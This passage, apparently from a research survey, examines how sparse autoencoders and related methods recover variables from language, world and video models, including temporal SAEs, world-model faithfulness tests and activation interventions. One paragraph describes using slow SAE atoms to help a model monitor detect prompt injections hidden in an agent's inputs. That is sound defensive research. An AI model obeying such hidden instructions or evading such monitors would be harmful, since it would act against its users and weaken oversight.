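| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
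| Activations of the trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| SAE codes of the trained network | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The SAE made almost no difference in the easy version and increased the error in the other two. In the medium version, it removed about three quarters of the trained network's advantage over the untrained one. The hard version is very weak evidence against the SAE, because even the raw activations did no better than random labels there.

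These results are weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the study tested only one small SAE with fixed settings. It had 128 atoms and could use 16 at a time. It trained on about 19,000 activations from 480 sequences of 40 symbols, and went through them twice. A larger SAE with more training, or one with a different sparsity rule, might do better.

Training clearly helped only in the medium version. In the easy version, an untrained network with random weights did nearly as well as a trained one, and the small difference could well be chance. The latest symbol usually reveals the hidden state in the easy version, and even a random network passes on some information about its input. Recovering the right transitions therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned them.

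The results for belief states were an even clearer reason for caution. A linear probe on the trained networks explained between 78% and 93% of the variance in the exact beliefs, but a probe on untrained networks was about as accurate. A probe given only the last four symbols was also about as accurate, and in the medium and hard versions it did considerably better. With Mess3, by contrast, Farrugia-Roberts found that the probe error kept falling during training, so the network must have learned at least the finer detail of the beliefs.

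Interventions provided better evidence that the trained networks use the recovered states. Abdullah X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the predictions changed. In the easy version, they changed much more when the replacement came from a different recovered state than when it came from the same one, a difference of 0.227 in KL divergence. The difference shrank to 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard version, where the network does not seem to have four distinct states.

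The random-weight baseline did much worse in the board games, where an SAE on a random network could reconstruct almost none of the board. Little of an Othello board can be inferred from the latest move, so a network has to combine many moves to determine what is on each square. A test with known states is therefore most informative when the state can't be inferred from recent input alone.

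## Do language-model features respect order in time?

The SAEs in the last section treated each position in a game or maze separately, even though each position follows from the one before. SAEs for language models usually treat text the same way, encoding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Three recent methods also use the order of the tokens, and each relies on a different assumption about how meaning changes over a text.

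### Independence as a built-in assumption

Suppose a text has T tokens with activations x₁, …, x_T. If we leave out the offset, an ordinary SAE minimises

(1/T) Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) )

where R is the sparsity penalty, such as the L1 norm. The encoder computes zₜ from xₜ alone, so each term of the sum involves only one token. Shuffling the tokens only rearranges the terms, which is why it doesn't change the best dictionary.

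Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as a statement about probabilities. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes, if we read the squared error as a negative log-likelihood and the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior. Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

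The codes are independent because the factors are separate, and they all have the same distribution because the factors have the same form. The number of active atoms must therefore have the same distribution at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth. TopK is stricter and fixes this number at k. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch, so it fixes only the average.

Neighbouring codes can still be dependent under this prior, because similar activations can have similar codes, but the objective doesn't reward that similarity. For example, using one "cup" atom with weight 1 for two successive tokens incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ, and so does using a different atom with weight 1 for each token. If both descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well, they have the same loss.

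### What real activations look like

Lubana and colleagues tested both assumptions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Up to 80% of the variance in an activation lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations, which is strong evidence against independence. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of the variance in an unstructured activation. The similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier also depended on the position in the text, so the statistics weren't constant.

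To test whether sparsity is constant, they compared activations at the same position across many texts and calculated the reciprocal of the average squared cosine between them. This equals m when the activations are spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

This is weaker evidence because the measure describes how much texts differ from each other, not how many atoms a single activation needs. Suppose every text begins with the same "introduction" atom and later switches to one of 100 topic atoms. The measure would rise from 1 to 100, even though each activation needs exactly one atom throughout.

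An SAE with a fixed number of active atoms may still represent a smooth change in the network's state as a series of jumps in its code. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activations around a point vary in more than k directions, an SAE with k active atoms can reconstruct them well only by switching atoms between nearby points.

### A predictable part and a new part

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits the code in two:

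xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

1. An encoder converts the current activation and all earlier ones into codes.
2. An attention layer combines the earlier codes into pₜ, the predictable part. The current activation helps determine how much each earlier code contributes.
3. An ordinary sparse encoder describes the remainder, xₜ − Dpₜ, with nₜ, the novel part.
4. Training minimises the total reconstruction error, but only nₜ has to be sparse.

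The independence assumption now applies only to nₜ. The predictable part can be understood as the part of the activation that the method can assemble from earlier activations. It isn't a forecast, because the second step uses the activation it is supposed to predict.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73–79% of the variance, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Lubana and colleagues then separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and compared them with the codes, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1:

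| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In 50 short stories with labelled events, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Ordinary SAE codes had low similarity either way. Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is unexpectedly the verb. The relations between the predictable codes for the subject, verb and object were nearly the same as in unambiguous versions of the sentences. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the codes reflect the correct reading, but a code that changes slowly and largely ignores individual words might produce the same result.

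The most relevant test for world models involved a hidden position. Nine unrelated words were placed on a 3 × 3 grid, and the model read a 500-token random walk that listed the word at each step. It had to infer which words were neighbours. A plot of the predictable codes clearly showed the grid, while ordinary SAE codes showed it only partly. Replacing the final code with that of another grid position changed the predicted next words as expected for four of the nine positions. The same edit didn't work with any ordinary SAE, though two of the four positions also responded to edits of the novel part.

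These results don't identify individual variables. Most of the evidence is plots and cosine similarities, and rotating all the predictable codes together would leave every similarity unchanged. Sparsity can't determine the axes either, because the predictable part needn't be sparse. When Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik later trained their own version on Gemma, its full code had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token.

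The boundary between the two parts also depends on training, which can assign the same content of an activation to either part. On Llama, the novel part often dominated until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that the model discards context there as it prepares to output the next word, in which case ordinary SAEs might suit deeper layers well.

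### Rewarding consistency between neighbours

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that the meaning of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the atoms for high-level features and the other 80% for low-level ones. The high-level atoms reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own, and the low-level atoms then help with the rest.

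An extra loss term makes the high-level code yₜ resemble that of the previous token:

−log [ exp s(yₜ, yₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(yₜ, yₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all token pairs j in the batch. The comparison with other pairs prevents collapse, because a code that was the same for every text would score poorly.

The full loss adds a second copy of this term with the two tokens' roles exchanged, so swapping the tokens in every pair leaves the total unchanged. A Temporal SAE's training therefore depends on which tokens are neighbours, but not on their order.

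The method reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Its codes made it easier to identify the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and they lost little or no information about parts of speech. The method also gave a better trade-off between changing the topic of generated text and keeping it coherent.

When Bhalla and colleagues changed the assumption by comparing each token with a random recent one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy in identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy for parts of speech fell by 0.10. Making half of the atoms high-level had a similar effect. The SAE's division into high-level and low-level features therefore depends partly on the designer's choices.

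The difference in smoothness between high-level and low-level features may not be very robust either. Bhalla and colleagues report that on Pythia the high-level features changed more smoothly, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.17 for the low-level ones (lower is smoother). When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, the low-level features were smoother on Pythia, scoring 0.11 compared with 0.18 for the high-level ones, but the high-level features were smoother on Gemma.

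Meaningful features needn't be smooth. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs commonly activate at scattered positions, and it proposes training on the average activation over a whole span of text instead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that a Temporal SAE is also limited because it still learns to reproduce individual tokens, even though it changes how their features relate.

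### A learned timescale for each feature

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first checked whether ordinary SAE features persist. They measured how much of the increase along a feature's direction remained in the model's activations τ tokens after the feature became active. As a control, they joined sentences from different sources into documents, which preserves continuity within sentences but not between them.

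The remaining increase fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural documents and as τ^−0.87 to τ^−0.92 in the shuffled ones. By these curves, about 26% of the value at one token would remain after 64 tokens in a natural document, but only 2–3% in a shuffled one. Much of the persistence therefore comes from the document's continuity.

But ordinary SAEs lose little of this information from their reconstructions. Adding each atom's previous activation back along its own direction removed only 0.4–0.9% of the reconstruction error. Using activations from shuffled documents instead did not reduce the error.

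A Persistent SAE builds the carry-over into the model. A BatchTopK encoder produces a sparse activation aⱼ for each atom j, which then updates a running state:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs xₜ from the states h. Training fits each λⱼ (a persistence coefficient here, not the sparsity penalty) together with the dictionary. If λⱼ is 0, none of the atom's state carries over to the next token. If it is 0.9, the state halves about every seven tokens unless the atom becomes active again.

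Most atoms had short memories. On Pythia-160M, the median λⱼ was between 0.134 and 0.142 across five ways of initialising the coefficients. The overall distribution is therefore repeatable, but Luo and colleagues didn't test whether the same atoms were slow each time. The median was higher in larger models, reaching 0.338 in Pythia-12B.

The slow atoms contained a lot of information about the subject of a text. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different subjects and trained linear probes to identify the current one. They also tried averaging the codes of an ordinary SAE over time, without retraining its encoder. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B:

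| Codes | Variance explained | AUROC, 1% of atoms | AUROC, all atoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| The same SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| The same SAE, with a learned λ for each atom | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 1% were random atoms in the first two rows and the slowest atoms in the last two. The Persistent SAE concentrated subject information in a few atoms much better. But with all atoms, simply averaging an ordinary SAE's codes identified the subject best, although it ruined the reconstruction. The subject information was therefore already in the ordinary codes, spread over many atoms and tokens.

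The slow atoms are smooth partly because the update multiplies every new activation by 1 − λⱼ. Before averaging, their activations were less smooth than those of an ordinary SAE.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow atoms help detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They used Gemma 2 2B to monitor records of another model's actions. A probe on the slow atoms still detected injections up to 350 tokens later, when probes on other features had fallen towards chance. Moving Gemma's activations along a direction built from 128 slow atoms also had the largest effect on its verdict. This is evidence that the monitor uses the combined direction, but the experiment didn't test single atoms or change the agent's behavior.

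The long detection range probably doesn't come from the running state alone. Among the example features that Luo and colleagues list, the largest coefficient is 0.918. At that rate, a state halves every eight tokens, so almost nothing would remain after 350. For such features, the signal must come from repeated activation, which requires Gemma itself to have retained the information.

### Speed is not the same as control

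All three methods reveal slow, contextual information that is hard to find in ordinary codes. They may also separate the true variables, depending on whether their assumptions suit the data. The theory of temporal identifiability shows that differences in persistence can separate a drifting cup from a drifting lamp. However, this approach can fail when variables affect each other.

A Persistent SAE, for example, carries each atom's state forward separately, as a decaying average. For the two carts joined by a spring, this works better for the sum and difference of the positions than for the positions themselves. It works even less well for a cup swinging on a spring, because a decaying average can't reproduce the swing.

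Sudden actions are also a problem. Suppose an atom for "cup on the left" has λ = 0.9 and someone pushes the cup to the right. Ten steps later, the atom's state is still at 35% of its old value. If pushes were common in the training data, minimising reconstruction error would tend to make λ smaller. The learned timescale therefore depends on how often people pushed the cup in the training data, as well as on how the cup behaves.

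Ordinary text can't show whether a feature would respond correctly to a chosen action, because it has an order but no record of outside actions comparable to push and dim. The joined passages come closest, since the experimenter decides when the subject changes. But the wording and style change at the same moment, so a feature that responds could be tracking the subject, the wording or the style. The random walk on the grid has a well-defined state, but the model is given only the places the walk went, not a separate command for each move. These experiments can therefore show only which features follow a sequence as it unfolds.

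## What sparse codes capture in trained world models

Unlike ordinary text, robot logs and simulator recordings contain both commands and their effects. A world model trained on such data has to predict what each command will do, so it seems a good place to look for variables such as a cup's position. But if the model has learned the wrong transition rule, even a perfect description of its activations would describe a system that behaves differently from the real one.

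### Are the dynamics there to find?

Let r(s) be the encoding of the state s, f the true transition rule and f̂ the learned one. The first condition for a faithful world model, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define it, is then

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a. To test it, they encode the start of an episode and apply f̂ repeatedly with the recorded actions, without giving the model any further observations. After H steps, they compare the predicted encoding ẑ with z, the encoding of what actually happened. Their score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is equivalent to

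LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where the sums run over episodes and z̄ is the average encoding. A perfect model scores 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0%. Because a nearly collapsed encoder can also score well, they separately train decoders to read the true state from the encodings.

LRC depends only on distances, so rotating every encoding leaves it unchanged. A model built on the blends u and v gets the same score as one built on p and b. But the rotation affects a planner limited to a few variables. Zheng and colleagues found that undoing a random rotation improved such planners but did not change measures that used all the variables together.

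Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three well-known designs on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing observations, and LeWM is a JEPA that does neither. The table gives results for the cart, with velocity error as a percentage of the error of a decoder trained on shuffled targets.

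| Model | LRC after 10 steps, from simulator state | LRC, from images | LRC, from images plus true velocities | Velocity error, from images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% | 38% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% | 81% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% | 99.6% | 10.2% |

Ten steps last only 0.2 seconds. The models received the true velocities only when encoding observations and had to predict them afterward. Receiving the true velocities helped TD-MPC2 a great deal and LeWM a little, but it didn't help DreamerV3, so poor velocity estimates explain only part of the gap between images and simulator state.

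A model can also control well while predicting poorly. A TD-MPC2 model given one image and the true velocities had an LRC of only 5% after 30 steps, yet it earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 earned by the version trained on the full state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of the model that choose and evaluate actions may compensate for its inaccurate predictions. They conclude that none of the three designs solves its tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. The evidence for this is much stronger for images than for simulator state, since LeWM trained on the cart's true state still had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps.

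Missing information can't be the whole explanation either. In another experiment, LeWM received the cart's full state, transformed by a fixed, invertible network. The model could control the cart when this network had one layer but not when it had two or three, even though the input still determined the state exactly.

In a further test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true simulator but added noise to its transitions. The reward fell even though the state remained perfectly decodable, so decodability doesn't guarantee good planning. SAEs have the same limitation, because an atom can match the cup's position exactly in a model that predicts the wrong effect for every push.

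World models can be trained to learn faithful dynamics. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict up to 40 steps ahead instead of one, and to predict the encoding's rate of change instead of its next value. Average LRC after one second was 96–98%, compared with 37–51% for their own one-step baselines. The best version controlled the pendulum and the arm well from images, but not the cart.

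Their results also show why faithfulness has a second condition, that no two states share an encoding. One of their cart models predicted its own encoding well, with an LRC of 89% after one second, yet a nonlinear decoder given that encoding could explain only 39% of the variance in the true state.

Repeatable encodings were not necessarily faithful. Encodings from independent training runs of LeWM agreed almost perfectly after a linear change of coordinates and a shift (R² of 99.5%), but the model's average LRC after one second was 0%. This agreement is also much weaker than agreement between individual features, because a linear change of coordinates can turn p and b into any blend of the two.

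### No single frame shows a velocity

LeWM encodes each frame separately, and its training target is the embedding of the next frame. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, prove that such a target can't identify velocity. If there is no motion blur, a frame o depends only on the positions q of the objects, so o = g(q). An encoder E then gives

z = E(g(q))

which contains no velocity. A cup passing the middle of the table to the right produces exactly the same frame as a cup passing it to the left, and therefore the same embedding. A larger encoder can't help. A probe could still guess the velocity if it happened to correlate with position in the data, but it couldn't tell these two cups apart.

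Suppose the predictor receives only this one embedding, the cup moves one unit per step, and both directions are equally common. If the embedding contained only the cup's position, the prediction with the lowest squared error would be the average of −1 and +1. The model would predict that the cup stays where it is, even though it moves at every step.

LeWM's predictor usually receives three frames, enough to compute velocity from the differences between them. But Zhang and colleagues found that linear probes for velocity did no better than chance on four official LeWM models, even with three embeddings, while probes for position reached an R² of about 0.95. They also gave the official model for PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, two starting states with the same positions and opposite velocities. The predicted futures diverged less than 1% as much as the true ones.

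The three-frame result doesn't hold in every case. The 10% velocity error that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report for LeWM came from a nonlinear decoder with three embeddings. With only one frame, the error was about 130%, worse than the shuffled control's. The two studies also used different tasks as well as different decoders. In the official version of PushT, for instance, damping is so strong that objects don't coast, so representing their velocity would help a model little.

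Zhang and colleagues' remedy, TI-JEPA, splits the embedding into a code for positions and a code for motion, and trains the model to predict both. A small network computes the motion code from the differences between successive position codes. The network has no constant terms, so a motionless scene gives a motion code of exactly zero. On a simulated pendulum, a linear readout of the motion code had a correlation of 0.88 with the true velocity. When a planner had to stop at a goal, it ended 55% closer with TI-JEPA than with a model that had no motion code.

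The features an SAE can find therefore depend on which activations it is trained on. No SAE trained on single-frame embeddings can have an atom that distinguishes the two moving cups. An SAE trained on the predictor's activations might have one, because the predictor receives several frames. An SAE trained on DreamerV3's recurrent state, which the proof doesn't cover, might also have one, because that state carries information from frame to frame.

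### Sparse codes as part of the model

LeWM's encodings are dense, so an SAE would have to find sparse features in them afterwards. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade et al., 2026) instead trains the world model itself to use a sparse code. The model is similar to LeWM, but its encoder sets negative values to zero, and the term that prevents collapse pushes the code towards the kind of sparse, non-negative distribution introduced in *Rectified LpJEPA*.

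LpWM's predictor takes the sparse code as its input, so the code is part of the model's computation. This removes a doubt that applies to SAEs, because the original network does not receive the SAE's code. Individual coordinates of LpWM's code may still have little effect on the predictions.

The theoretical case for sparsity starts from an extreme version in which only one coordinate is active at a time. Divide a table of length 1 into ten cells of width 0.1, and let the code z be a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the cell that contains the cup and 0 everywhere else. This is called a one-hot code. A push of 0.1 to the right moves the 1 to the next place in the list, which a matrix can do. In general, each action a has a matrix P(a) that sends cell i to whichever cell contains f(cᵢ, a), where cᵢ is the centre of cell i. The transition rule is then

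z′ = P(a)z

which is exactly linear in z, however nonlinear the true rule f may be. All the nonlinearity has moved into the division into cells.

Representing a state by its cell loses precision. Let ε be the largest distance between a state and the centre of its cell, and suppose that f never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor L. Kuang and colleagues prove that the decoded prediction is off by at most (L + 1)ε after one step. On the table, L is 1 and ε is 0.05, so the error is at most 0.1. Smaller cells reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many cells for a state with two dimensions and 64 times as many for one with six.

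### Shifting the grid

The proof requires only that the cells place every state within ε of a centre. Many divisions do this equally well, so the proof does not support the conclusion that features with such simple dynamics must be the true variables.

Shifting all the boundaries on the table by half a cell, with an extra cell to cover the ends, replaces the feature "cup between 0.2 and 0.3" with "cup between 0.25 and 0.35". The new code is just as sparse, its dynamics are just as linear, and the same error bound applies. This ambiguity follows directly from Kuang and colleagues' proof, though they don't discuss it.

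With two variables, rotating the grid also changes the code. Square cells with sides parallel to p and b give one code, and the same cells rotated by 45 degrees, with sides parallel to u and v, give another. Apart from the cells at the edges, both codes need about the same number of cells and have the same error bound. Even in the first grid, each feature stands for a combination of the two variables' values, such as "cup left, lamp bright".

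The argument fails where the dynamics change abruptly. Suppose the left half of the table tilts left and the right half tilts right. Two cups on either side of the middle then move apart however close together they start, so no finite L exists and the theorem doesn't apply. A cell that straddles the middle gives both cups the same prediction, and making the cell smaller doesn't reduce the resulting error. Placing a cell boundary exactly in the middle avoids this error. Features that mark where the rules change can therefore improve prediction, even when different ways of dividing the space in between predict equally well.

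### What LpWM gains from sparsity

LpWM's learned codes are far from one-hot. Between about 30% and 65% of their coordinates are active, compared with about 1% in the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues. The theorem doesn't apply to such codes, so Kuang and colleagues tested whether these codes still make prediction easier. They trained LpWM and LeWM with predictors of increasing complexity and used each model to plan.

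A simple navigation task was too easy to show a difference, because a linear predictor was enough for both models. PushT is harder:

| Predictor on PushT | Advantage of LpWM in planning success |
| --- | --- |
| Linear, one frame | None, since both models fail |
| Linear, three frames | 11–23 percentage points |
| Fixed linear rule plus a nonlinear layer | 24–57 points |
| State-dependent linear rule plus a nonlinear layer | 36–45 points |
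| Transformer | Little or none |

The ranges cover codes with 384 to 4,096 coordinates. Sparsity helped most when the predictor was neither too weak for the task nor strong enough to work well with a dense code. LpWM also outperformed a second dense model, trained with a different anti-collapse term, VICReg. In that comparison its advantage remained even with a large transformer, so sparsity is probably not the only property of the code that affects planning.

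These gains are good evidence that a sparse code can simplify the transition rule. They are little evidence that the code's coordinates match the world, because the shifted grid would also simplify the rule.

A second experiment tested the match more directly. An agent moves around a room divided into four or nine zones, each of which adds its own constant drift to every movement. As on the tilted table, the rule changes abruptly at the borders. Linear probes identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy from the support (the set of active coordinates) alone, but they recovered the agent's exact position better from the sizes of the weights than from the support. Kuang and colleagues call such a code mode-factored, meaning that the support mainly shows which rule applies and the weights give the details of the state.

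Probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because each zone is a region of the room and any support that encodes position well enough also reveals the zone. Kuang and colleagues offer more convincing evidence by mapping how much the support at a reference point overlapped with the supports at 400 places in the room. The overlap was high within the same zone and dropped sharply at the borders, even when the images didn't show the zones. In that case, the model could only have learned the borders from how the agent moved. But the overlap describes the support as a whole, so no single coordinate has to correspond to a zone.

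### A penalty that changed what the support tracks

Kuang and colleagues then trained LpWM on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. Contact changes the transition rule, because the arm's movements affect the cube only when the gripper touches it. If the support marks such changes, it should stay fairly stable until contact begins or ends.

They measured the change in support between successive frames as 1 minus the overlap, using the overlap score from the SAE retraining tests. At first, the changes mainly tracked the arm's movement and were almost unrelated to contact.

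They next added a penalty on changes between successive codes, the temporal Jaccard loss. At the highest setting, the pattern had reversed:

| Correlation of support changes with | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement of the arm | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Movement of the cube | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Contact with the gripper | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Planning success did not change.

Someone who studied only the first model might report that its sparse features register the robot's own motion, but the second model's features seem to register what happens to the cube. Both models learned from the same recordings, with the same architecture, and were equally useful for planning. The difference came from a term that the designers added and could set to any strength.

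The likely mechanism is simple. The arm moves in almost every frame, so a support that follows it changes constantly and incurs a large penalty. The cube moves only occasionally. The model can reduce the penalty by representing the arm's position with gradual changes in the weights and switching coordinates on and off only when the cube starts or stops moving. (Gradual changes aren't free, since the training version of the penalty also counts changes in the weights.)

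If this is right, the penalty favours rare changes rather than changes in the transition rule. The two are hard to separate in these recordings because the cube rarely moves without contact. If someone occasionally switched on a lamp, the support might track the lamp just as well, even though the lamp has no effect on how anything moves. Conversely, if the robot kept tapping the cube, contact would become frequent and the support might stop tracking it.

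Planning success may have stayed the same because the task was too easy. The goals were only 25 steps away, and Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that such a short task may not reveal differences between models. A harder task might favour one of the two codes. The figures are correlations from ordinary episodes. Moving the arm without touching the cube, and then moving the cube while the arm stays still, would show much more clearly what the support responds to.

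Kuang and colleagues similarly conclude that, in the original model, sparsity alone may not make changes in the support correspond to meaningful events. Their results on the cube are encouraging for anyone who already knows which events matter and can adjust the penalty until the features track them, but less so for someone who hopes to discover those events from the features.

### Features and probes in video models

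Large video models learn from recordings without a log of actions, and researchers have studied them with both SAEs and supervised probes. A probe trained on the true speed or direction can show that the model contains this information, but not that an SAE would find it.

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image model applied to each frame, and on the video model VideoMAE. The SAE features were unstable from frame to frame. In DINOv2, the average correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames was 0.435 for the raw activations and 0.277 for the SAE's codes. They attribute the drop to the TopK rule, because a small change in the activation can push one feature out of the top 64 and bring in another. Any threshold should cause some loss, however, since nonlinear functions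 of a variable tend to lose correlation over time faster than the variable itself, as in the proof for LeJEPA.

They reduced the flicker by adding a loss term modelled on the Temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues. In the smoothest version, the correlation rose to 0.462, above that of the raw activations, but the share of variance that the SAE explained fell from 45% to 28%. As with LpWM's penalty, the designer's settings determine how persistent the features are.

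Dokme and Vishwanath trained a probe to classify actions from the codes of one temporal SAE. Deleting the SAE's ten most important atoms reduced the probe's accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while deleting ten random atoms had no such effect. This shows which atoms the probe relies on, but not whether VideoMAE or DINOv2 uses them.

The probe's accuracy isn't good evidence for the dictionary either. It was 19.6% with an SAE whose decoder directions were random and frozen, and 19.7% with a fully trained one, although the random SAE reconstructed the activations much worse. The labels, such as "pushing something from left to right", also describe whole clips and don't give any object's position or velocity.

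Probes give clearer evidence about motion. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tested VideoMAE-v2 and V-JEPA 2, a large video JEPA, on synthetic videos of a rolling ball. These models encode patches that extend over several frames, so the proof about single frames doesn't apply to them. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. Information about physics was strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the output. An SAE trained on the last layer, as in most of Dokme and Vishwanath's experiments, may therefore miss variables that are easier to find in earlier layers.

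Direction occupied many axes of the activations. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read direction, removed the axis it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the probes did no better than chance. Changing the activations along one of these axes hardly affected the readout, while changing them along all the axes together moved it to within half a degree of the target.

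The ball still has only one direction of motion, so the 40 to 50 components need not be separate variables. Many of them could be overlapping copies. Joseph and colleagues found that some seemed to form pairs, like the sine and cosine of an angle. They also found units that each responded most to a different direction and together covered the full circle. An SAE could turn such a representation into dozens of atoms, each active for a narrow range of directions. Each atom would track the ball's motion without being a variable for its direction. The boundaries between the ranges could shift around the circle without making the description worse, as with the phases of the cup on its spring.

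## Does the model use the features? Interventions in simulators and robot policies

To find out whether a model uses a variable, researchers change the variable inside the model and check whether the output changes to match, as the maze experiments did with connections. Simulators and robots are harder to test this way because their variables are continuous, depend on each other and keep changing while the model runs.

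### Replacing one quantity in an activation

Suppose a probe reads the cup's position from an activation h along a unit-length direction d. The researcher takes a second activation h*, the donor, from a frame where the cup is somewhere else, and copies only the part that lies along d:

h_new = h + (d·h* − d·h) d

The network then finishes its computation from h_new. If it uses the position stored along d, its predicted cup position should shift towards the donor's, and its prediction for the lamp should not change.

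One can correlate the change in the output with the difference in position between the two frames, over many pairs of frames. A correlation near 1 means that the output follows the copied value. Any edit disturbs a network a little, so the experiment needs controls. One control copies along a random direction, and another uses a probe trained on shuffled labels, which has learned nothing about the cup. Both should give a correlation near zero.

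### A pendulum's energy

*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) applied this test to a small network that predicts a pendulum's next angle θ and angular velocity ω from the current ones. The pendulum has no friction, so its energy, ½ω² − g cos θ, where g is the strength of gravity, stays constant during a swing. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00. Yet when Liao and Cao replaced the energy with a donor's, the correlation with the change in the predicted next state was −0.01.

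Liao and Cao then trained a separate readout on the same frozen activations to predict the highest angle of the swing, which depends only on the energy. With this readout, the same replacement gave a correlation of +0.97. They conclude that a network's training objective determines whether it uses a quantity, and that a probe can't show whether it does.

The first result makes sense because the angle and velocity fully determine the next state, so the network can predict it without using the energy. The same pattern appeared in a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters. A probe recovered kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but replacing it gave a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's own prediction.

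The +0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two tests use the same network and differ only in the readout. A readout trained to predict an energy-related quantity from activations that contain the energy in linear form would almost have to use it. The result shows that the replacement works as an edit and that the new readout uses the energy, but not that the original network would have used the energy if it had been trained differently. Liao and Cao's experiment on a simulated wave is better evidence that the objective matters, because it compared separately trained networks. The network trained to predict the next state barely represented the energy (R² of 0.13), while the one trained on an energy-related target represented it almost perfectly (0.99).

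Redundancy can also hide a network's use of the energy, because if several directions store it, replacing one leaves the other copies intact. Liao and Cao saw signs of this when they varied the size of networks with an energy-related target. The correlation was 0.70 with 16 units but only 0.19 with 64, although the R² was 0.98 both times. A more conservative analysis of the pendulum's energy readout gave 0.17 instead of 0.97. A score near zero therefore doesn't rule out use. Liao and Cao partly answer this objection by replacing up to 16 directions at once, which still affected the next-state prediction no more than random edits did.

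Their measure can also fail to detect that the network uses the pendulum's energy. A pendulum has the same energy whether it swings left or right. Suppose that copying in a higher energy made the network predict a faster swing in whichever direction the pendulum was already moving. The predicted velocity would then rise in about half of the pairs and fall in the other half, so the correlation would be near zero. The regression slope, which they also report, would be near zero too. The size of the change, ignoring its sign, would reveal the effect. At least one of the published scores must also be wrong or mislabelled, since Liao and Cao give a correlation of −1.02 for linear momentum and a correlation cannot be below −1.

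They also report that the gap between the two correlations predicts which models fail on unfamiliar data. Across twelve models, the gap had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. But six models had learned a misleading shortcut and scored 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two groups. The result is still useful because a probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve models and so could not tell the groups apart.

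Liao and Cao tried an SAE only once, on a pendulum network trained on an energy-related target. The best of the SAE's 64 atoms had a correlation of 0.84 with that target. Deleting this atom changed the output seven times as much as deleting a random one, but the change was still small because the information was spread over about 58 atoms.

### Correcting a quantity that drifts

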